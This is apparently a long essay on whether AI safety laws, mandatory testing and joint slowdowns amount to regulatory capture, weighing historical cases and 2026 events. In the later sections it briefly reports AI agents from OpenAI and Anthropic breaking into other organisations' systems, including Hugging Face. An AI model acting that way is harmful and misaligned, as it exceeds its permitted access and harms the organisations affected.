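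Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries without the requirement. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978 and found that research became less productive in both, though the decline was steeper in America. This suggests the requirement did have an effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Some of the missing drugs were also no loss, because the old system had let many useless drugs through. The FDA had experts review about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective.

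The capture charge depends more on which companies lost. Thomas (1990) found that the FDA's rules sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while the largest companies gained sales from weaker competition. This is the best evidence here that a safety rule can enrich large firms at the expense of small ones.

In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter writes that the companies with most to gain from the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both "tooth and nail". He also explains how an honest regulator could end up favouring established companies. An agency that has reviewed ten of a company's products knows more about that company than about a newcomer, so it will approve the established company's next product sooner even if it is equally cautious with both. Carpenter says this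 model fits the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's does.

An AI testing agency would probably develop the same habit. The agency might have examined a dozen OpenAI models by the time a start-up submitted its first. The habit could form without bribery or lobbying, so rules against lobbying would not prevent it.

### Did the big packers want meat inspection?

Critics of regulation often cite the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which Congress passed after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the large packers welcomed inspection because it reassured foreign buyers and burdened their smaller competitors.

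The packers wanted foreign buyers to trust American meat, and had accepted some export inspection in the 1890s. But they fought the first draft of the 1906 bill, which would have charged them a fee for each animal and made them print dates on cans. Their allies in the House removed both provisions and had taxpayers pay for inspection, at $3 million a year. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this was corrosive capture of a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

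The effect of the 1906 meat inspection law on small firms is uncertain. The law covered companies that sold across state lines or abroad, so a medium-sized packer in those markets had to meet the same sanitary standards as Armour or Swift. Slaughterhouses that sold only within their own state were exempt from federal standards until 1967. A few companies already dominated the trade when the law passed, and the government was prosecuting them as a trust, so inspection did not necessarily cause their later dominance. The largest packers' share of cattle slaughter fell over the following decades and did not rise steeply until the late 1970s.

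A company can also gain from a rule without hurting anyone else. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024) argues that technology companies often seek regulation to reduce their legal risk, and that Meta probably supports a federal law on children's apps mainly because fifty state laws would be worse. The packers' wish for an official stamp on exports fits this account at least as well as it fits Kolko's.

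### Peltzman's revision of Stigler

Peltzman came to think Stigler had claimed too much. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976), he argued that the money and effort that politics takes limit how much even the dominant group can gain. A regulator who needs support from consumers as well as producers will not give the industry everything it wants.

Peltzman went further in an article for the theory's fiftieth anniversary, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. He called the theory's 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". In his view, the theory fitted truck limits and licensing but did not predict the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, which the affected industries "invariably resisted". He therefore distinguished between creating a regulation, which industries often resist, and operating it, which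 they do much to shape.

In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls learning in government how hard it is to remove a rule once companies have adapted to it. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the shippers who would have gained did little. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee to drop it. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, because inflation had made lower prices politically valuable and the government was paying for a bankrupt railroad. Within another five years, Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

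According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman still thinks large companies bear the costs of drug approval and the Dodd-Frank Act much more easily than small ones do.

### An audit rule with an exemption

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the closest match for the Illinois audit requirement. Congress passed it almost unanimously after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. One provision requires a public company's managers to assess its internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check their assessment.

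Audits cost small companies more relative to their size. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that median audit fees were $1.14 per $100 of revenue at companies worth $75 million or less, and 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors, and Congress permanently exempted those companies in 2010.

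The exemption protected small companies but gave them a reason not to grow. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies near the limit invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which kept them below it. In 2010, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the limit. He found that the audits made reported earnings more cautious, as the law intended, but on balance reduced the value of the small companies that had to have them. His result suggests that the exemption was sensible, but it is weak evidence about large companies, for which the same audit costs much less per dollar of revenue.

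Under the AI laws, the strength of this incentive would depend on the cost of compliance. With the earlier invented cost of $1 million a year and a revenue threshold of $500 million, a company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit would need $5 million in extra sales to cover the cost. Only a company that expected revenue between $500 million and $505 million would profit by staying below the threshold, and a fast-growing AI developer would soon pass through that range. The incentive would be much stronger if audits cost $25 million, since the range would then extend to $625 million.

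### Small banks after Dodd-Frank

Andreessen used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as his main example of a reform that helped the companies it was meant to restrain. Large banks had lobbied against much of it. Its heaviest requirements applied to banks with at least $10 billion or $50 billion in assets, depending on the requirement, but small banks still had to follow other new rules, including some on mortgages.

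Community banks lost 12 per cent of their market share after the law passed, compared with 6 per cent in the four years before it, according to calculations by Marshall Lux and Robert Greene reported in *Too Big to Fail vs. Too Little to Lobby* (2015) on the conservative website The Patriot Post. The faster loss is consistent with Andreessen's claim, but community banks had been shrinking for decades, and very low interest rates after the financial crisis also reduced their profits. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall in new bank openings would have happened without any change in regulation.

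Banks' behaviour is better evidence of what regulation costs them than their complaints are. *Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, measured how many banks kept their assets just below a Dodd-Frank threshold, because a bank that gives up growth to avoid a rule reveals roughly what the rule would cost it. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than banks had reported. The same method could test claims about the AI laws once enough companies are near the thresholds.

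Congress loosened the rules for small and medium-sized banks in 2018, with support from 33 Democrats in the House and 17 in the Senate, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Less Regulation Isn't Necessarily Better*. The law raised the asset threshold for stricter oversight from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to weaker supervision after the change. Like the revenue threshold in the AI laws, such an exemption can protect competition but also exclude from the rules a company whose failure would hurt many people.

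### Websites and apps after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use the personal data of people in the EU. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and most of its requirements apply to small companies too.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 sites, appearing to browse from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. Within a week of the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

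To see whether large vendors gained, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On a scale of market concentration where a monopoly scores 10,000, the vendors' score rose from 146 to 171, equivalent to a market of 68 equal companies shrinking to 58. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

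Overall concentration was back to its old level by the end of the year, though advertising remained 6.3 per cent more concentrated. The recovery does not prove that the law was harmless. The market had been growing anyway, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about fines. Google may have gained because websites thought a large vendor would expose them to less legal risk. Businesses that buy AI models could reason the same way, even if a safety law exempted start-ups.

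The losses among phone apps were larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they accounted for only about 3 per cent of total use. The decline in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, so the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. *Study*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, presents these results alongside critics' warnings that the law would entrench the largest companies.

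It is hard to be sure how much of this the law caused. In the following year, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 per cent of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else contributed too. Apps that requested sensitive permissions were nearly twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that did not, which suggests the law played a part. However, Janßen and colleagues counted apps rather than companies, so their study is better evidence that fewer apps entered the market than that large developers gained.

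They estimate that the GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate leaves out privacy benefits that users do not notice. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, though it had begun falling before the law took effect. Polish students surveyed before that date valued four of the law's new rights at about €6.50 a month in total. These figures measure different things and cannot be subtracted from one another, so whether the GDPR did more good than harm remains a matter of judgement.

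### Which of these are like the AI laws?

California's and New York's disclosure laws are most like Sarbanes-Oxley, because they require large companies to document what they do and exempt smaller ones from most of the work. Illinois's law, which requires annual audits, is closer still. The GDPR is a poorer comparison, although critics of AI rules use it more often. It restricted the data that many apps depended on for their income and applied to developers of almost any size, whereas California's SB 53 does not restrict what a small company may build or sell.

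A rule requiring approval before release would be more like the drug law. The agency could say no, and a developer would earn nothing from a model while waiting for approval. A large company could keep selling its older models, but a start-up might have no other product. The airline case would be relevant only if officials could also consider whether the market needed another developer. As with meat inspection, the government could reduce the burden on small companies by paying for the tests.

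Exemptions for small companies are also harder to defend under an approval rule. Drug law requires small companies to prove that their products work because patients face the same risk whoever makes the drug. A legislature that required tests of start-ups' models for the same reason would risk the effects on small companies that Thomas found in the drug industry.

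## What do commercial motives explain about the warnings and the accusations?

Whether an AI law shuts out small companies depends on its requirements, which anyone can check without knowing its supporters' motives. Motives matter more for judging how dangerous AI is, because few people can examine a frontier model themselves. The rest rely on warnings from researchers and executives, many of whom own shares in AI companies, and on reassurances from investors who also own shares.

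A motive makes someone's testimony weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite view. Suppose a listener puts the chance that some danger is real at 10 per cent and then hears a warning. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give that warning if the danger is real (W₁) and if it is not (W₀):

new estimate = 0.1 × W₁ / (0.1 × W₁ + 0.9 × W₀)

With invented figures for W₁ and W₀, the estimate changes as follows.

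| Speaker | W₁ | W₀ | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing to gain or lose | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| An executive who gains from warning | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 11 per cent |
| An executive who would warn in any case | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
| An employee who loses money by warning | 30 per cent | 1 per cent | 77 per cent |

If an executive would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, the warning gives a listener who puts the risk at 10 per cent no reason to change that estimate. Lowering it to 1 per cent because the executive is self-interested would be a mistake. Likewise, if an investor would call any AI law capture, the accusation is no evidence for or against a particular law, which may still be bad.

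### Do warnings help sell AI?

*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are implying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. It also says the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026) likewise argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings advertise the technology's power.

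This differs from the capture charge because capture requires a rule, while a sales pitch to investors and customers can work even if legislators do nothing. The two aims can also conflict, because a company cannot sell a model while a government agency is still deciding whether to allow it.

The best historical example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld from general release in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI's work. The column says Anthropic used the same marketing technique when it announced its Mythos model, which came with a slick video.

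By the summer of 2026, however, the danger had become real. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations.

Such disclosures might be a form of boasting. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, thought the incidents showed off the models' abilities, even if many of those giving warnings were sincere. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought they looked more like a sign that companies had not mastered their own models than like publicity.

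O'Kane's reading fits better with what the companies did not disclose. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed, according to *Axios* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. A company that wanted to advertise dangerous behaviour could have disclosed many more incidents, though it might also have published the impressive ones and hidden the embarrassing ones.

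### The share offering

Critics also note that the warnings of September 2026 came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had also raised money in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, and it releases models every few months, so nearly any warning will come close to a release or a funding round. A fair test would compare how often the company issues warnings in the weeks before such events with how often it does so in other weeks.

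The money at stake was large. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The seven founders sold about $280 million of shares each, or 1.4 per cent of their holdings, according to Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, though nobody can force them to do so. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that 80 per cent at $112 billion. If they keep the promise, they will still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each.

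Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that the prospect of an apocalypse did not put investors off, although a company that told investors its product might kill them would ordinarily expect a lower share price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) explains why their reaction can be rational. If the fears are exaggerated, shareholders profit. Extinction would make Anthropic shares and government bonds equally worthless, so an investor choosing between them can ignore it. The share price is therefore weak evidence of whether investors believe the warnings, and the company loses little by giving them.

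Asking for regulation is riskier for a company than warning of danger. A law that let the government block a model would reduce the company's profits even if no catastrophe ever happened. Anthropic asked for such a law in June, five months before the offering. If it only wanted to impress investors, it could have described the danger without asking for the law.

Anthropic may also benefit in two ways that don't require a law small developers cannot meet. The technology newsletter Newcomer considers the company's fears sincere but notes that supporting regulation has helped it recruit and keep the best researchers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suggested a political benefit when she told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military AI systems that are killing people.

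### Donors who own shares

A few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety outside the companies, and two of the best known are also investors in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had given more than $580 million to AI safety, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic.

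Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The round valued the company at $623 million, less than a two-thousandth of its value at the share offering. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) says the size of his stake is not public and that later rounds have diluted it considerably. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic could easily have raised the same money elsewhere. Even so, he can give more when the companies whose technology he fears gain value.

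The order of events makes it unlikely that these investments created the donors' concern. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's organisation, Coefficient Giving, funded AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled that people found this interest very strange about ten years ago. He also said Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

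Owning shares could still influence which remedies a donor supports. A donor protecting an investment in Anthropic would prefer audits and published safety plans to a ban on training new models. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants such a ban. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, though Coefficient may just think her campaign is a bad use of money. She thinks the donors' money produces rules that are too weak, which is nearly the reverse of the capture charge.

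The conflict of interest will probably grow. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that he expects Anthropic's employees might become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that could review the company's safety claims. Coefficient has acknowledged that it provides too large a share of the field's money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

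### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and each of his three main allies had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay for staff on loan to the government.

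Critics told Politico that the fellows would turn Congress towards distant dangers and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. They feared what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation. People who cite the fellows as evidence that large developers want strict rules are making a different accusation from the one Politico reported.

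Remco Zwetsloot directs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship. He replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets the host offices decide what fellows work on and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. He added that former employees of AI companies are often critical of those companies. Zwetsloot had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than an AI company would have paid them.

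His answer deals with direct instructions from donors, but a donor can have influence without giving instructions. Paying for AI specialists makes an office more likely to work on AI, and fellows bring the assumptions of the people they trained with. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million and that another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders.

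There is less evidence of what the fellows achieved. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Two of its profiles mention work on export controls for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying those chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law. The fellowship is good evidence of access and some evidence of influence over chip policy, but it does not show that anyone obtained a safety rule to keep small developers out.

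### People who warned without a stake

Some of the best-known warnings came from people who did not yet have an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Soon afterwards he called for governments to regulate it. He may have changed his mind several times since, but he did not invent the fear to protect OpenAI.

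Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many people outside the industry, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Academics have motives too, such as attention and grants, but Dennett would not have profited from a licensing law that shut out start-ups. These outsiders signed independently of the companies' commercial interests, but they sometimes relied on the companies' claims, because outsiders learn much of what they know about frontier models from the developers.

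Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that his colleagues really believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade: "This is not a marketing stunt." He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares that would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

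Those remaining shares give him little motive, because he called for a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably have hurt OpenAI's value. His support for Anthropic was also qualified. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he is sincere and some evidence that his colleagues, whom he knew, are sincere too, but it cannot show that they are right. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. TechCrunch's Anthony Ha objected that this was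 a personal estimate with no calculation anyone could check. Ha is right about the number, but a company using warnings to promote itself would be unlikely to admit that it has no plan.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns and advised Coxon before Coxon resigned. He distrusts the companies' warnings for a different reason. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's willingness to act. Someone can therefore believe both that the danger is real and that the companies are using it for their own ends.

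### Costs that outsiders cannot easily check

Companies also cite the money they lose by being careful. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says the company reported significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that new monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In September it again paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its hacking tests and riskier training in August, then resumed most of that work.

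If the pauses cost as much as OpenAI implied, they are better evidence than an essay about risk. But OpenAI gave no total in dollars, and outsiders cannot see which training runs it had planned or whether it moved the computers to other profitable work. They could see a later release date, but it could have other causes. OpenAI did let two outside organisations analyse the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Redwood Research, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025.

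OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop. Its models had broken into another company's systems, which could lead to lawsuits and frighten customers. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but not that it would also pause to prevent a danger that threatened everyone except its customers.

A binding promise to stop would be more convincing. Anthropic has instead removed a pledge to halt development if it cannot control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). That may be a realistic response to competition, but critics can fairly give the company's remaining voluntary commitments less weight.

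### What the accusers own

Venture firms rarely examine their own commercial motives as closely as they examine those of large AI companies. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, argues that each large company's position on AI safety follows from how it makes money. He writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favour closed models because they have invested in them and sell the computing that runs them. Harrison, a general partner at the venture firm Contrary, does not say what his firm owns, though the piece ends with a standard notice that Contrary's clients may take any investment position in the companies he discusses.

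Andreessen Horowitz's interests are more mixed than its attacks on large developers suggest. It has a stake in OpenAI, as Transformer noted during the fight over SB 1047, and it led a large investment in the French developer Mistral in December 2023. A barrier to new competitors might help OpenAI and hurt Mistral. The firm also backs many companies that build on other developers' models and want them cheap. Outsiders can't calculate which rule would make the firm the most money without knowing the size of each stake. But all of its investments would avoid some cost if there were no rule.

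Meta's interest is easier to follow because it earns most of its money from advertising. It can give a model away and still profit if outsiders' improvements make Facebook and Instagram better. Free models also limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Harrison thinks this is why Meta supports open models, and the same interest gives Meta a reason to oppose any law that restricts publishing them. Meta's objection that nobody can recall published weights is still true, despite this motive. Meta's scientists also don't always follow its commercial interest. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement in July 2026 saying that society may need a way to buy time, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

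David Sacks had a more serious conflict of interest than other investors because he held public office when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. American law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers, which allow such work if the government judges the official's remaining financial interest too small to influence it. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold much of their AI and cryptocurrency investments, but Gizmodo reports that questions about his position continued.

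A waiver records the government's opinion of a conflict of interest, but the conflict remains. Still, commercial motives do not fully explain Sacks's attack, because California's SB 53 exempts nearly all start-ups and blocking it would have saved a typical venture-backed company almost nothing. He would have had more to gain if he expected stricter laws to follow, or he may simply have believed what he wrote.

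Anthropic's defenders have investments as well. Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" after Sacks's attack. He is a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which he said had invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has complained of excessive alarm about AI, also has a commercial interest, because his company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

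### Crying capture to avoid rules

"Reverse regulatory capture" is when an industry opposes a rule by calling it regulatory capture. The accusation works best on people who distrust big companies, because it gives them a reason to side with some of those companies against a regulator. Chamber of Progress, which Google had helped to fund, did something like this when its website quoted a claim that SB 1047 was a power grab by big corporations.

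The writer who proposed the term suggests being equally suspicious of companies that ask for a rule and companies that oppose it. Another test is what people said before they had money at stake, and whether their views changed when their interests did. The writer also recommends watching how people argue, since personal attacks may be a sign that someone is pushing a convenient story.

Checking earlier statements is the most useful of these tests, and the results are mixed for both sides. Altman feared AI before OpenAI existed, but his company grew less enthusiastic about binding rules in 2024 and more enthusiastic again in 2026. Anthropic asked for stricter rules in 2026, about when it had forecast in 2024 that it would. Meta promoted open models when it was trying to catch up, pulled back from them and then returned to them. However, people can also change position because of new evidence,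 and someone whose interests never change may repeat the same self-serving view for decades.

How people argue is less reliable evidence, because a polite executive may be misleading people. Andreessen called his opponents "cynical operators", which is a poor argument, but an angry investor may still be right about a bill.

The idea of reverse capture can also be abused in the way it describes. If supporting a rule proves capture and opposing it proves reverse capture, nothing a company does can count in its favour. Calling an argument reverse capture also doesn't answer it. Lofgren and Eshoo's worry about SB 1047 still needed a reply, even though Google was on their side.

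## Would mandatory testing and joint slowing put the leading firms in control?

California's and New York's disclosure laws do not let officials stop a company from releasing a model. In 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving the government that power and letting competing developers coordinate a slowdown. Stigler thought control over entry was among the most valuable things an industry could get from the state, and antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against these proposals than against the disclosure laws. How much stronger depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether a statute or a private agreement limits the speed of development.

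### What Amodei proposed and how Altman answered

In June Amodei proposed a testing system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if the results showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

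By September he wanted to slow development itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.
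2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work, and for the speed limit Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

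Sam Altman quickly agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier development, and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

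President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* offers Stigler's theory as a reply. Without the president's support, only the voluntary parts of the plan have begun.

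### Queues, audits and standards

A law that forbids release until an evaluator has finished creates a queue, and qualified evaluators are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said her organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If models arrive at random and the tests vary in length, the average time in years from submission to result in a simple queue is

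W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of models that evaluators can test in a year and λ is the number that companies submit. Evaluators who can test 12 models and receive 10 will take six months on average. If they could test 20, the average would fall to about five weeks. An agency that has just enough staff on paper will therefore still cause long delays.

The wait would hurt a newcomer most, since it has no older models to sell. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year on research would spend $250 million during a three-month delay. Anthropic's draft bill would cover companies that spend just over $1 billion a year, even if they had no revenue. A ten-person start-up would not have to wait, so the company most likely to be hurt is a rich newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which is also the kind that could most threaten Anthropic. Evaluators might also work faster on models from developers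 they already know, as Carpenter believes the FDA does with drug companies.

The cost of the audits matters less. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its systems. If six evaluators each earned $400,000, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or about 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Staff time and computing would add to this, but a company that can train a frontier model can afford it.

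Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already performs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that he believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. A rule copied from Anthropic's own procedures would cost it little and force competitors to reorganise, much like Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless product standard. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following his framework, which partly supports Karpf's argument. But the waiting period Amodei wants is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic imposes on itself, so that part of the law would cost the company something.

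A standard based on the leading firms' own safety documents could also be too easy for them to meet. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 but uses a different policy to make its real decisions. He supports compulsory risk reports but asks who would decide whether they were good enough, and doubts anyone could write a rule that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

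Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei did ask for protection against arbitrary decisions in his June essay, though he did not explain how it would work.

Amodei denies that he wants to protect Anthropic. In August he wrote that the company tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", and that the effects of regulation depend on its content, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The exemptions for small companies support his denial, but they do not help a well-funded newcomer, and how long it was delayed would depend on how many evaluators the government could find.

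### When does a slowdown become a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output or fix prices instead of competing. Two AI developers could profit from an agreement to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose each earns the following annual profit, in billions of dollars, depending on what both do. The figures are invented.

| | Its rival races | Its rival slows down |
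|---|---|---|
| The company races | 2 | 6 |
| The company slows down | 0 | 5 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each earns $2 billion. If they could trust each other to slow down, both would save on training and each would earn $5 billion. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want the same agreement as one that feared catastrophe, so outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its enthusiasm for a joint slowdown.

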